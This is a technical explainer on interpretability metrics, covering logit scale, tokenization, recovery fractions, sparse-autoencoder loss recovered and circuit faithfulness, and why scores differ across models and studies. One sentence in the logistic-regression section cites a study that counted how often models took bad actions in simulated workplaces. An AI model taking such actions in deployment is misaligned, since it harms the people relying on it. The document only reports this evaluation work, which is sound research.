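Scale changes much more during training. Over the top 500 tokens, the slope in Pythia-410M was 0.20 before training, 1.13 after 512 steps and 1.57 at the end. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that logit differences between answer choices keep growing during training. If a head's effect in logits grows between two checkpoints, the head may contribute more to the task, or the model's logit differences may have grown in general.

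The ten models were all base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Most AI assistants are instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. This tuning usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer continuations. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of continuations at each step of a model's output. Tuning typically cuts this number by a factor of 2 to 5, and at the start of a response it can fall from 12 to 1.2.

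Instruction tuning raises calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by different amounts in different model families. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. With the same prompt format for both versions, the error rose from 6 to 8 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B, from 4 to 24 in Qwen3 4B and from 6 to 38 in Gemma 3 4B. No standard correction for instruction tuning would therefore fit all three. Accuracy improved in each of them, so the tuned models' confidence must have risen more than their accuracy.

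Two instruction-tuned models can also be about equally accurate but have very different logit scales. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) had models choose between lettered options and read the probabilities from the letters' logits. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B averaged 88.4% and 88.3% accuracy across seven sets of questions. On a separate set, the temperature at which each model's probabilities best predicted the right answers to multiple-choice questions was 5.96 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen.

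If both models favor one of two options by 6 logits, the raw logits imply 99.8% confidence for each. Dividing by the fitted temperatures lowers this to 73% for Gemma and 98.7% for Qwen. A short round of fine-tuning reduced Gemma's temperature to 1.47, so fine-tuning could shrink an effect measured in logits severalfold without changing which components produce it.

The same problem arises when developers combine several models and follow whichever is most confident. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) warns that this favors overconfident models, whether or not they are reliable. It instead has every model score each candidate and averages the scores, which gave better results than letting each model score its own candidates.

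### Vocabulary size and competing tokens

A model that spread its probability evenly over V tokens would give each one a log-probability of −ln V, which is −10.8 for the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and −12.5 for the 256,000 of Gemma 2. Learning to give the right token a probability of 50% would raise its log-probability by 10.1 in GPT-2 and 11.8 in Gemma 2, even though the final probability is the same. The logit difference between two tokens would start at 0 in both models.

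Vocabulary size matters much less once a model is trained. Narashiman and colleagues fitted a power law in which the probability of the token at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. Under this fit, extending the vocabulary from 50,257 to 256,000 tokens adds less than 0.5% to the softmax denominator, even with the smallest α they found.

The probability assigned to the main competing tokens matters more. The table shows, for two invented models, the effect of a patch that adds 2 to the logit of Mary and changes no other logit.

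| | Weaker competition | Stronger competition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of all tokens except Mary and John, before | 49.5% | 90.0% |
| Probability of Mary, before and after | 49.5% → 87.9% | 9.8% → 44.6% |
| Logit difference, before and after | 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| **Gain in logit difference** | **2** | **2** |
| **Gain in log-probability** | **0.57** | **1.51** |
| **KL divergence between the two outputs** | **0.44** | **0.29** |

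The patch is more than twice as strong in the model with stronger competition when measured by log-probability, but weaker there when measured by KL divergence. Only the logit difference is the same in both models, because it does not depend on the competitors.

### Answers with several tokens or several spellings

A logit difference requires a single token for each answer, and vocabularies disagree about which words are single tokens. Suppose a tokenizer has a token for "John" but splits "Mary" into "Ma" and "ry". The log-odds between the names are then

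log [p(Mary) / p(John)] = logit of Ma − logit of John + log p(ry after Ma)

If a tokenizer splits "Mary" into "Ma" and "ry", and the model gives "Ma" 30%, "John" 2%, and "ry" 60% after "Ma", the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" are 2.7 at the first token and 2.2 for the whole name. The whole-name figure includes the log-probability of "ry", so it also depends on the other tokens that could follow "Ma". If "Mark" also starts with the token "Ma", a patch that switched the model from "Mary" to "Mark" could leave the logit difference at the first token unchanged.

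Tokenizers can differ greatly in how they split numbers. The greater-than task relies on GPT-2 writing the last two digits of a year as one token. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) explains that GPT-2 has single tokens for the most frequent years and splits rarer ones in two, so the prompt only suits the rarer years. If a model writes one digit at a time, a single prediction doesn't give the total probability of the valid endings. For a war that began in 1745, a next digit of 4 could lead to 1744, which is invalid, or to 1748, which is valid.

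Tokenization can also change what a patch replaces. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez et al., 2026) studied how Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" In all of them, patching the position of each number's first digit changed the answer's logit. But Llama 3's tokenizer groups up to three digits in a token, while the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 tokenizers separate every digit. The same patch therefore replaces "192" in Llama 3 and only "1" in the others.

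Spelling variants are easier to handle. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments in three language models, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for the four opposite answers, and subtracts the logarithm of the second total from that of the first. Like an ordinary logit difference, this score doesn't change when a constant is added to all logits. If a model divided the probability of approval evenly among the four spellings but put all the probability of disapproval on "No", the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" would be lower than this score by ln 4 (about 1.4). The lists need checking for each model, since a long word such as "Unacceptable" may be a single token in one vocabulary and several in another.

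Many researchers avoid these problems by keeping only items whose answers are single tokens, but this changes the sample. Mueller and colleagues chose names that are single tokens in all the models in their benchmark, so every model gets the same prompts, but each added model can shorten the list of usable names. Tokenizers tend to give whole tokens to frequent words, so the remaining names are probably common in the models' training data.

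Tanyel and Ayvaz instead filtered the words in some of their tasks separately for each model. This keeps more items, but the models are then tested on different ones. For ten combinations of a model and a sentiment task, the filter left too few sentences to meet their minimum of 20 independent test groups. Four of the ten involved SmolLM2-360M.

### Final normalization and logit caps

Two operations at the end of the network also affect the scale of logit differences. The first is the final normalization, which divides the last vector in the residual stream by a measure of its size, so anything that makes the vector longer without favoring a token shrinks all logit differences.

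*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 and other models that do this by writing large vectors in directions the output matrix almost ignores. They have little direct effect on any token, but they lengthen the final vector and so make the model less confident. If such a neuron made the vector 25% longer, a logit difference of 4 would fall to 3.2 and one of 10 would fall to 8, even though the neuron carries no information about Mary or John. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that the same neurons had almost no effect on the output in versions of GPT-2 without normalization.

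A model can therefore adjust its logit scale from one prompt to the next. This also affects direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's contribution by multiplying its output by the output matrix. Bhardia and colleagues' formula omits the final division. The omission doesn't change how components rank within a prompt, but it leaves their contributions in units that differ between prompts and models.

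The second operation is a cap on the logits. Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024, passes each raw logit x through the function

30 · tanh(x / 30)

Small logits barely change, while large ones level off just below 30. The table shows the effect on two tokens whose raw logits are 4 apart.

| Average raw logit of the two tokens | Difference before the cap | Difference after the cap | Odds after the cap |
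|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.99 | 54 to 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.14 | 23 to 1 |
| 30 | 4 | 1.68 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 42 | 4 | 0.87 | 2.4 to 1 |

The last row is realistic, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the raw logits of the answer tokens in Gemma 2 9B were typically about 42, or 1.4 times the cap. At that level, a component that adds 1 to a raw logit adds only 0.22 to the final one. Adding a constant to all the raw logits also changes the output, because the cap is nonlinear. Logit differences are convenient because components' contributions to them add up and because they equal log-odds, but in Gemma 2 the first property holds only before the cap and the second only after it.

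Tanyel and Ayvaz used the slope of the output to predict the largest effect that patching a single direction of the final vector could have. In the 13 models without a cap, the true maximum was typically 96% to 100% of the prediction. In Gemma 2, which has a cap, the true maximum was clearly above the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks, typically by 26%. When they removed the cap, which changes only the final logits, the maximum was never clearly above the prediction. The prediction is too low with the cap because it uses the slope at a point where the cap is especially flat. Methods that estimate patching effects from gradients to save time may therefore make larger errors in capped models.

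According to Geuter and colleagues, Gemma 4 still caps its logits between -30 and 30. Two capped logits can be almost 60 apart, so the cap doesn't prevent overconfidence. Gemma 4 is the model whose logits needed dividing by about 6.

### The warning from logistic regression

Social scientists face a similar problem when they compare logistic regressions between groups. Logistic regression is often derived by assuming that each person has a hidden score, equal to βx plus random noise with spread σ, and that the outcome is "yes" if the score is above zero. Researchers can estimate only the ratio β/σ from the outcomes. If outcomes in one group depend more on things the researcher didn't record, x can therefore have a smaller coefficient in that group even though β is the same in both.

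The sociologist Paul Allison raised this problem in 1999 using data on biochemists' promotions. Publishing articles seemed to improve men's chances of promotion more than women's, but part of that gap could have come from a difference in σ between the two groups. In 2010, Carina Mood extended the warning to comparisons between samples and between regressions with different sets of variables.

A language model's logit scale resembles 1/σ. If Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are equally accurate, but Gemma's logits must be divided by a temperature four times as high to be calibrated, a larger effect in Gemma may reflect only its larger logit scale.

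However, the analogy fails in an important way because researchers can read a language model's logits directly, whereas regression coefficients have to be estimated from yes-or-no outcomes, which can't separate β from σ. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. At temperature 1, this noise has the same known spread in every model. A logit difference therefore exactly determines the odds between two tokens, and the scale of the logits is a real property of the model that researchers can measure or change.

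Allison's warning applies fully when researchers record only outcomes. In its study of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, for example, the UK AI Security Institute estimated odds ratios from whether a model took a bad action in each run.

### Putting models on a common scale

The most direct remedy is to divide each model's logits by a fitted temperature. Geuter and colleagues fitted their temperatures to the correct answers, which works well for comparing Gemma 4 with Qwen3.6 because the two are equally accurate. In general, though, a model that is wrong more often will get a higher temperature even if its logits are no larger, so the correction depends on accuracy as well as logit scale.

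To compare a model before and after instruction tuning, it makes more sense to match the tuned model to its base version. *BaseCal* (2026) describes earlier work by Luo and colleagues that does this by fitting one temperature to the tuned model's probabilities. A single temperature has the advantage of never changing the order of the tokens. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that more flexible corrections, such as Platt scaling, can reorder them.

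One temperature per model may not be enough, though. Gemma 4's best temperature was 5.96 for multiple-choice questions and 7.24 for yes-or-no questions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their original versions at seven temperatures. Changing the temperature did not match the results of fine-tuning, even when the best temperature was chosen afterwards for each prompt. Training changes which tokens have the highest logits as well as the size of the gaps between logits, and dividing by a constant can undo only the change in the gaps.

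Another remedy is to divide the effect by the model's clean logit difference. This cancels any factor that multiplies all the logits, as the 50% in the first table shows. But the result measures the effect relative to the clean difference rather than its size in logits, so it can rank models differently. In the earlier example of models A and B, the patch's effect in logits was twice as large in B, but it was 100% of the clean difference in A and 80% in B.

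Dividing an effect by a reference change helps only if that change is large and has the right sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide effects by the change in log-odds from replacing the whole prompt. On two versions of the indirect-object task, this change was about −15 in Gemma 2, which means the model named the wrong person. The prompts lacked the special token that Gemma 2 expects at the start of a text. With that token, the change was between 10.7 and 12.9.

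Division also doesn't cancel a constant that differs between runs. Bhardia and colleagues describe their patching score as a normalized logit difference, but their formula uses the logit of a single token. If all the logits shift by the same amount between the clean and patched runs, that score changes even though the model's output probabilities don't.

Researchers can also divide a logit difference by the standard deviation of the model's logits. If logits follow the line that Narashiman and colleagues fitted, the standard deviation of the top 2,000 logits is close to the slope α. An effect of 4 logits would be 2.8 standard deviations in their least sharp model and 2.4 in their sharpest, so the correction would hardly change a comparison between these base models. It might matter more for instruction-tuned models, but the spread across thousands of unlikely tokens may not reflect how strongly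 a model favors one likely token over another.

A spread measured on shared text may be more relevant. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares how improbable each word of an answer is under several models, first rescales each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the words of the question. It uses the question because those words should be about equally improbable under all the models. An interpretability study could similarly divide each model's logit differences by their spread over a fixed set of prompts, although the result would depend on the prompts.

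Ranks avoid the scale problem if the scale is the same on every prompt. If it varies, prompts with large logits count for more in the average and can change the order of the heads. The meaning of a rank also depends on the number of components, since a head ranked fifth is fifth of 576 in Qwen2.5-3B and fifth of 1,024 in Llama 3 8B. Bhardia and colleagues' main finding is that a few heads in the middle or later layers stand out in the Qwen models, while in the other families the relevant information appears earlier and is spread over more components. This finding holds up better than a comparison of magnitudes would, because multiplying all of a model's logits by a constant would not change it. But it can't show whether the leading head in Qwen matters more than the leading head in Llama.

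## Does the same recovery fraction mean the same thing in two studies?

Recovery fractions from two studies may not be comparable, even if both are reported as percentages of the same thing. Dividing an effect by a reference gap cancels a model's logit scale, but the studies can still divide by different gaps, average in a different order or intervene in opposite directions.

The recovery fraction for a patch is one case of a more general formula:

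recovery fraction = (patched − baseline) / (full − baseline)

"Full" is the score of the intact model, "baseline" is its score after the researcher removes the behaviour or the information behind it, and "patched" is its score after the intervention. The meaning of a recovery fraction of 0 or 1 depends on which runs supply these three scores.

### Three variants of the formula

In their study of misleading subspace patches, Makelov and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 small name the wrong person. They patched in activations from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order and scored each patch by its fractional logit difference decrease:

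1 − (patched / clean)

This is 1 minus a recovery fraction whose baseline is a logit difference of 0, where the model gives both names equal probability.

*A Implies B* (2024), a study of how Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models solve short logic puzzles, uses a calibrated logit difference. It pairs each puzzle with an altered version that has a different answer, then patches activations from the altered version into the original. With every logit difference taken as the altered answer minus the original answer, the score is

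(patched − original) / (altered − original)

The third variant, loss recovered, comes from work on sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations with a short list of ingredients. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it in a form equivalent to

(loss with zeros − loss with approximation) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

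where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and "zeros" means that the researcher has replaced the activation with a vector of zeros.

| Score | Fractional logit difference decrease | Calibrated logit difference | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | The patch strengthened the original answer | The patch strengthened the original answer | The approximation is worse than zeros |
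| 0 | The patch changed nothing | The patch changed nothing | The approximation is as bad as zeros |
| 1 | The model is indifferent between the answers | The model prefers the other answer as strongly as on the altered prompt | The approximation costs nothing |
| Above 1 | The model prefers the other answer | The model prefers the other answer more strongly than on the altered prompt | The model predicts better with the approximation than without it |

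The measures in the first two columns differ by a factor of two in a simple case, although they look alike. Suppose the original answer's logit is 4 higher than the other answer's on one prompt and 4 lower on the altered prompt. A patch that makes the two logits equal scores 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. A patch that fully reverses the difference scores 200% and 100%.

Makelov and colleagues' results ranged from −8% for patching a whole MLP layer to 140.7% for patching one direction in the residual stream. On a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.5, a score of 140.7% means the difference fell to −1.4. A score above 100% doesn't guarantee that most answers flipped. Patching another direction scored 111.5%, but the model gave the wrong name on only 45.1% of prompts. Either a minority of prompts with large reversals raised the average, or a third word outranked both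 names on some prompts.

Scores well below 100% can also matter. One patch scored 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of the answers, so accuracy would have hidden most of its effect. (That patch was the illusory one in the MLP layer, but genuine components can have partial effects too.)

### How the baseline sets the score

The general formula can be rewritten as

recovery fraction = 1 − (full − patched) / (full − baseline)

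The recovery fraction is one minus the shortfall divided by the gap, where the shortfall is how far the patched run remains from the full model and the gap is how far the baseline is from the full model. For a given shortfall, a lower baseline widens the gap and raises the score. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and a circuit has 3, the circuit recovers 75% against a baseline of 0 and 87.5% against a baseline of −4. Both baselines are realistic for the John-and-Mary task. A corrupted prompt with unrelated names gives a logit difference near 0, while one that swaps the giver and receiver reverses its sign.

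A small gap also makes the recovery fraction imprecise. If a patch gains 4 logits and the gap is 5 ± 0.2, the fraction is 80%, with a range of 77% to 83%. If another patch gains 0.24 logits and the gap is 0.3 ± 0.2, the fraction is again 80%, but the range is 48% to 240%. If the margin of error were slightly larger than the gap, even the sign would be uncertain. Gaps become this small when the model can barely do the task, when the two prompts have nearly the same effect, or when saturation pushes the clean and corrupted scores close together.

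### The same ratio in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used a similar fraction for decades. When a treatment works partly through an intermediate factor, they split its total effect into an indirect effect, which passes through that factor, and a direct effect, which doesn't. The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. If a drug prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients, 6 of them by lowering blood pressure, the proportion mediated by blood pressure is 60%.

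*A Implies B* describes activation patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, in which the prompt is the treatment, the patched component is the intermediate factor and the logit difference is the outcome.

The proportion mediated is unreliable when the total effect is small and sampling noise is large relative to it. In simulations published in 1995, David MacKinnon and colleagues found that the ratio was unstable in samples of fewer than about 500 people unless the effects were large. The proportion is also hard to interpret when the direct effect opposes the indirect one. If the drug prevents 10 strokes by lowering blood pressure but causes 8 by another route, the total effect is 2 strokes prevented, so the proportion mediated is 500%. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele advises against using the measure when the two effects have opposite signs. The usual advice is to report the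 direct and indirect effects with confidence intervals and to treat the proportion as a supplement.

This advice suits interpretability too. Noise is the easier problem, because running a model on 10,000 more prompts costs far less than recruiting 10,000 more patients. Opposing effects are harder to avoid, because models contain components like GPT-2 small's negative name movers. If some heads add 10 logits to the right answer and others subtract 8, restoring only the helpful heads recovers 500% of the 2-logit gap, however many prompts the researcher uses. Reporting +10 and −8 separately describes the model much better than any percentage.

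### Averaging before or after dividing

Most studies combine many prompts. They can average the scores and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose there are two prompts and the baseline is 0, as in the fractional logit difference decrease.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 5 | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| Logit difference after intervention | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
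| **Recovered** | **80%** | **1,000%** | **98% or 540%** |

Dividing the averages (a ratio of means) gives 2.5 / 2.55, or 98%, while averaging the two percentages (a mean of ratios) gives 540%.

The second prompt accounts for almost all of the 540%, although the model has hardly any preference on it. If its full-model difference were −0.1 instead of 0.1, its ratio would be −1,000% and the mean of ratios would fall to −460%. The ratio of means would barely change, from 98% to 102%.

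The ratio of means is more stable because it is an average of the individual ratios, weighted by each prompt's full-model difference. Here, Prompt 1 gets 98% of the weight and Prompt 2 gets 2%. The resulting recovery fraction, also 98%, doesn't describe the intervention well. It suggests near-perfect recovery, but the intervention fell short by 1 logit on one prompt and overshot by 0.9 on the other. The average absolute error is 0.95 logits, or 37% of the average full-model difference.

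The two averages also measure different things. The ratio of means gives the share of the total effect recovered across the prompts, so prompts on which the model has a strong preference dominate. The mean of ratios gives the average share per prompt and counts each prompt equally. A few tiny denominators can dominate that mean, so the median of the ratios is a safer summary of the per-prompt share. Some researchers drop prompts on which the model has little preference, but the result then describes only the remaining prompts.

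Published studies differ in whether they divide or average first. In their 2023 subspace study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda divided on each prompt and then averaged the ratios. More than 99% of their prompts had a positive logit difference, so few ratios had the wrong sign, but a positive difference can still be close to zero. The same researchers averaged before dividing in their 2024 paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. *A Implies B* also averages over its prompts, usually 60, before dividing. Such choices partly explain why the circuit for the indirect-object task has received different scores in different papers.

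### Restoring and destroying

Recovery fractions also depend on the direction of the patch. Restoring a component in a corrupted run brings back some share of the behaviour, and destroying it in a clean run removes some share. These two shares generally don't sum to 100%, so if restoring a head recovers 75% of the behaviour, destroying it won't necessarily remove 25%.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and only two heads, A and B, matter. The table shows four ways they could interact.

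| How the heads interact | Only A clean | Only B clean | Restoring A | Destroying A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 3 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 150% |
| B partly backs up A | 3 | 2 | 75% | 50% | 125% |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When effects are additive, the two fractions are equal. The fractions sum to 100% only when A alone does exactly as well as B alone, which happens in the last two rows for opposite reasons. We can therefore learn a lot about how the heads interact from the separate fractions, but little from their sum.

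The recovery from restoring A in the corrupted run has one true complement, which is the loss from destroying everything except A in the clean run. The two always sum to 100% because both interventions produce the same final state, in which A is clean and the rest is corrupted. In the second row, restoring A recovers 75% of the gap and destroying B loses 25%.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland separated the pure indirect effect, measured with the treatment otherwise absent, from the total indirect effect, measured with the treatment otherwise present. The first corresponds to restoring a component and the second to destroying it. The difference between them is an interaction, meaning the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the system.

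The fractions are even harder to add up when components act in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output recovers the whole behaviour, because that output already reflects the head's effect, but restoring only the head recovers nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Destroying the head, the neuron or the input word removes the whole behaviour. A study that restores components could therefore report 100% for one component, while a study that destroys them could report 100% for each of several components in the same circuit.

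Backup components mainly lower the fractions measured by disabling a component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that supplies 2 logits of a 4-logit gap would shrink the gap by only 0.6 logits, so the head would appear to account for 15% of the gap instead of 50%.

Studies that test both sufficiency and necessity sometimes use a different denominator for each. Makelov and colleagues (2024) tested whether approximations of GPT-2 small's activations were sufficient and necessary for the indirect-object task. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations with the approximations and divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one. For necessity, they removed the approximations from the activations and divided the resulting drop in logit difference by the drop from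 replacing the activations with their average.

Sufficiency and necessity scores can diverge even for a useless approximation. Suppose the normal logit difference is 3.5, and replacing some activations with their average lowers it to 2.8. An approximation that always outputs the average would score 80% on sufficiency, because it keeps 2.8 of the 3.5. It would fail the necessity test completely, because removing it would cause no drop.

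### Sparse autoencoders and loss recovered

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its encoder computes a strength for every direction and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds the results to produce the approximation, called the reconstruction. Language models seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have entries, so a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers use sparse autoencoders in the hope that each learned direction corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as the text being in French.

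A readable list of concepts is of limited use if it leaves out what the model relies on. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) explains that the "loss recovered" metric tests for such omissions by running the model three times on the same text, once with the original activations at one layer, once with their reconstructions and once with zeros. In each run, the researcher records the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

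In the best-known example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but by another measure, substituting its reconstructions made GPT-4 as bad at predicting text as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

The two results are compatible because zeroing the residual stream discards so much information. The autoencoder worked on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where zeroing removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text. Gao and colleagues warn that even a very poor reconstruction can score highly against such a baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda add that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so they consider replacing activations with an average slightly more principled.

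The following invented numbers show how the baseline affects the scores of two autoencoders at the same layer. The original loss is 2.00.

| | Autoencoder 1 | Autoencoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with reconstructions | 2.18 | 2.36 |
| Added loss | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| **Recovered against zeros (loss of 12.00)** | **98.2%** | **96.4%** |
| **Recovered against the average activation (loss of 7.00)** | **96.4%** | **92.8%** |

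A paper that tested Autoencoder 1 against the average and a paper that tested Autoencoder 2 against zeros would both report 96.4%, although Autoencoder 2 does twice the damage. The comparison is sound within either row, where Autoencoder 1's unrecovered share is half of Autoencoder 2's (1.8% versus 3.6%, or 3.6% versus 7.2%). The baseline cancels when researchers compare unrecovered shares at one layer of one model on the same text.

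Recovery fractions from different parts of a model aren't directly comparable, because the gap between the baseline loss and the original loss can differ. Suppose replacing one attention head's output with its average adds only 0.02 to the loss, and an autoencoder for that head adds 0.008. That autoencoder recovers 60%, compared with 98.2% for Autoencoder 1, but Autoencoder 1 adds more than 20 times as much loss. In Makelov and colleagues' 2024 results, most of the autoencoders trained on general text recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaced activations with their average. These autoencoders approximated activations at particular points in the indirect-object circuit, where the gaps may be small. The scores therefore don't show that they damaged GPT-2 small more than OpenAI's autoencoder damaged GPT-4.

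### Measuring the damage in training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed the compute comparison because a raw loss is hard to interpret, and a recovery fraction measured against zeroed activations makes reconstructions look too good. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers use more compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A researcher measures the model's loss with the reconstructions substituted, uses this relationship to estimate how much compute would have produced a model with that loss, and divides the estimate by the compute used to pretrain the real model.

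The measure replaces an artificial baseline with one that developers already care about. It also spreads out scores that loss recovered squeezes together near 100%. But it depends on the curve that links loss to compute. A common form of that curve is

loss = floor + A / C^α

where C is compute, A and α are fitted constants, and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. If the reconstructions add an amount d to the loss, and the real model is r above the floor, the compute-equivalent share is

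(1 + d/r)^(−1/α)

Suppose r is 1 and d is 0.12. The share is about 10% if α is 0.05 but 32% if α is 0.10. The same added loss therefore gives a share about a third as large for a family of models that improves more slowly with compute.

Stronger models also get lower shares for the same added loss. If α stays at 0.05 but the model is only 0.5 above the floor, the same 0.12 of added loss gives a share of 1.4% instead of about 10%. The lower share may fairly describe how much training the added loss would undo, but a falling share across model generations isn't evidence that autoencoders are getting worse at reconstruction.

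The 10% figure for GPT-4 also comes from a narrow test. Gao and colleagues trained and tested their autoencoders on 64-token passages and substituted reconstructions at one layer. The result doesn't show what would happen in long documents, or whether errors would accumulate if reconstructions replaced the activations at every layer. Outside researchers can't easily check the figure because they would need GPT-4's activations and a suitable compute curve for its model family.

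Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. A smaller model might lack knowledge that GPT-4 has, while GPT-4 with reconstructed activations might keep that knowledge but fail on rare grammatical patterns. The 10% therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder preserved 10% of GPT-4's abilities, or that researchers understood 10% of the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one direction at a time without revealing anything interesting.

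### Zero and average baselines since 2025

Studies still use zeros as a baseline despite the warning about them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, defines loss recovered against zeros. So do *Beyond Redundancy* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *ProtSAE* (2025), a study of models trained on protein sequences, measures loss recovered against zeros but reconstruction error against the average activation. An autoencoder that always output the average would therefore get no credit for reconstruction but could get substantial credit for loss recovered.

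In a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that loss-recovered scores with zero and average baselines are not comparable. Researchers could convert one into the other if papers reported the three losses behind each score:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × old gap / new gap

The conversion is exact for autoencoders because the run with reconstructions doesn't depend on the baseline. It would fail for most activation patching, where the corrupted prompt is the baseline and also supplies the rest of the patched run.

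Using zeros does little harm to SAEBench's own rankings, which compare autoencoders at the same layer of the same model. The benchmark covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The two models have different gaps, so their scores shouldn't go into one ranking.

Even a sound ranking by loss recovered may not identify the most useful autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka type, which learns broad and specific concepts together, recovered less loss than two simpler types. But when the autoencoders used between 40 and 200 directions per token, it did best on five of the benchmark's eight measures, including tests of whether it kept different concepts separate.

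Small denominators can also distort comparisons of how noisy a benchmark's tests are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Scores on one test of whether concepts are separate averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021, or 23% of the average. Scores on a test of removing misleading associations averaged 0.351, with a standard deviation of 0.022, or 6%. The first test looks almost four times as noisy in percentage terms because its average is smaller, but the standard deviations are nearly equal. Two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by about the same amount, 0.083 on the first test and 0.086 on the second, before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart.

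Variance explained, the other standard score for autoencoders, also has a problem with its denominator. It compares the squared error of the reconstructions with the squared distance of the activations from their average. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few extremely large values can put 70% to 99.9% of this variance along a single direction, which autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

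The dominant direction accounts for different shares of the variance in different models (70% in Gemma 2 9B and 97% in GPT-2), so equally good reconstructions get different scores. If an autoencoder for each model reconstructed that direction perfectly and missed 20% of the rest, it would explain 94% of the variance in Gemma and 99.4% in GPT-2.

Delisle and Tan measure the effect on the model's predictions as added loss instead of a fraction, which avoids having to choose a baseline. In any model, an added loss of 0.1 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 10%. Comparing models still requires using the same text and adjusting for vocabulary, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions over the same passage.

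## Can circuit faithfulness scores be compared across circuits, tasks and discovery methods?

Two circuit faithfulness scores are directly comparable if they were computed with the same model, prompts, metric and method of ablating the rest of the network. Published scores rarely meet these conditions. Even when they do, a high score shows only that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour by itself, not that the model depends on the circuit or that the circuit is specific to the task.

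### Six choices behind each score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that researchers make whenever they ablate part of a network to test a circuit. The table lists these choices and shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they measured 87% faithfulness for their indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Choice | Main options | Indirect-object circuit |
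|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components, connections between components, or full paths from input to output | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Zeros, an average, the value on another prompt, or noise | An average |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit's description | Only those outside |
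| Direction | Destroy information in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, on topics from gender bias to sports facts, and found that no two made all six choices the same way. Four of the studies destroyed clean information outside the circuit, while three restored it inside the circuit during a corrupted run. Both methods test whether the circuit is sufficient, but the second lets more clean information travel outside the circuit, because later components can receive a restored component's output through connections that the circuit leaves out.

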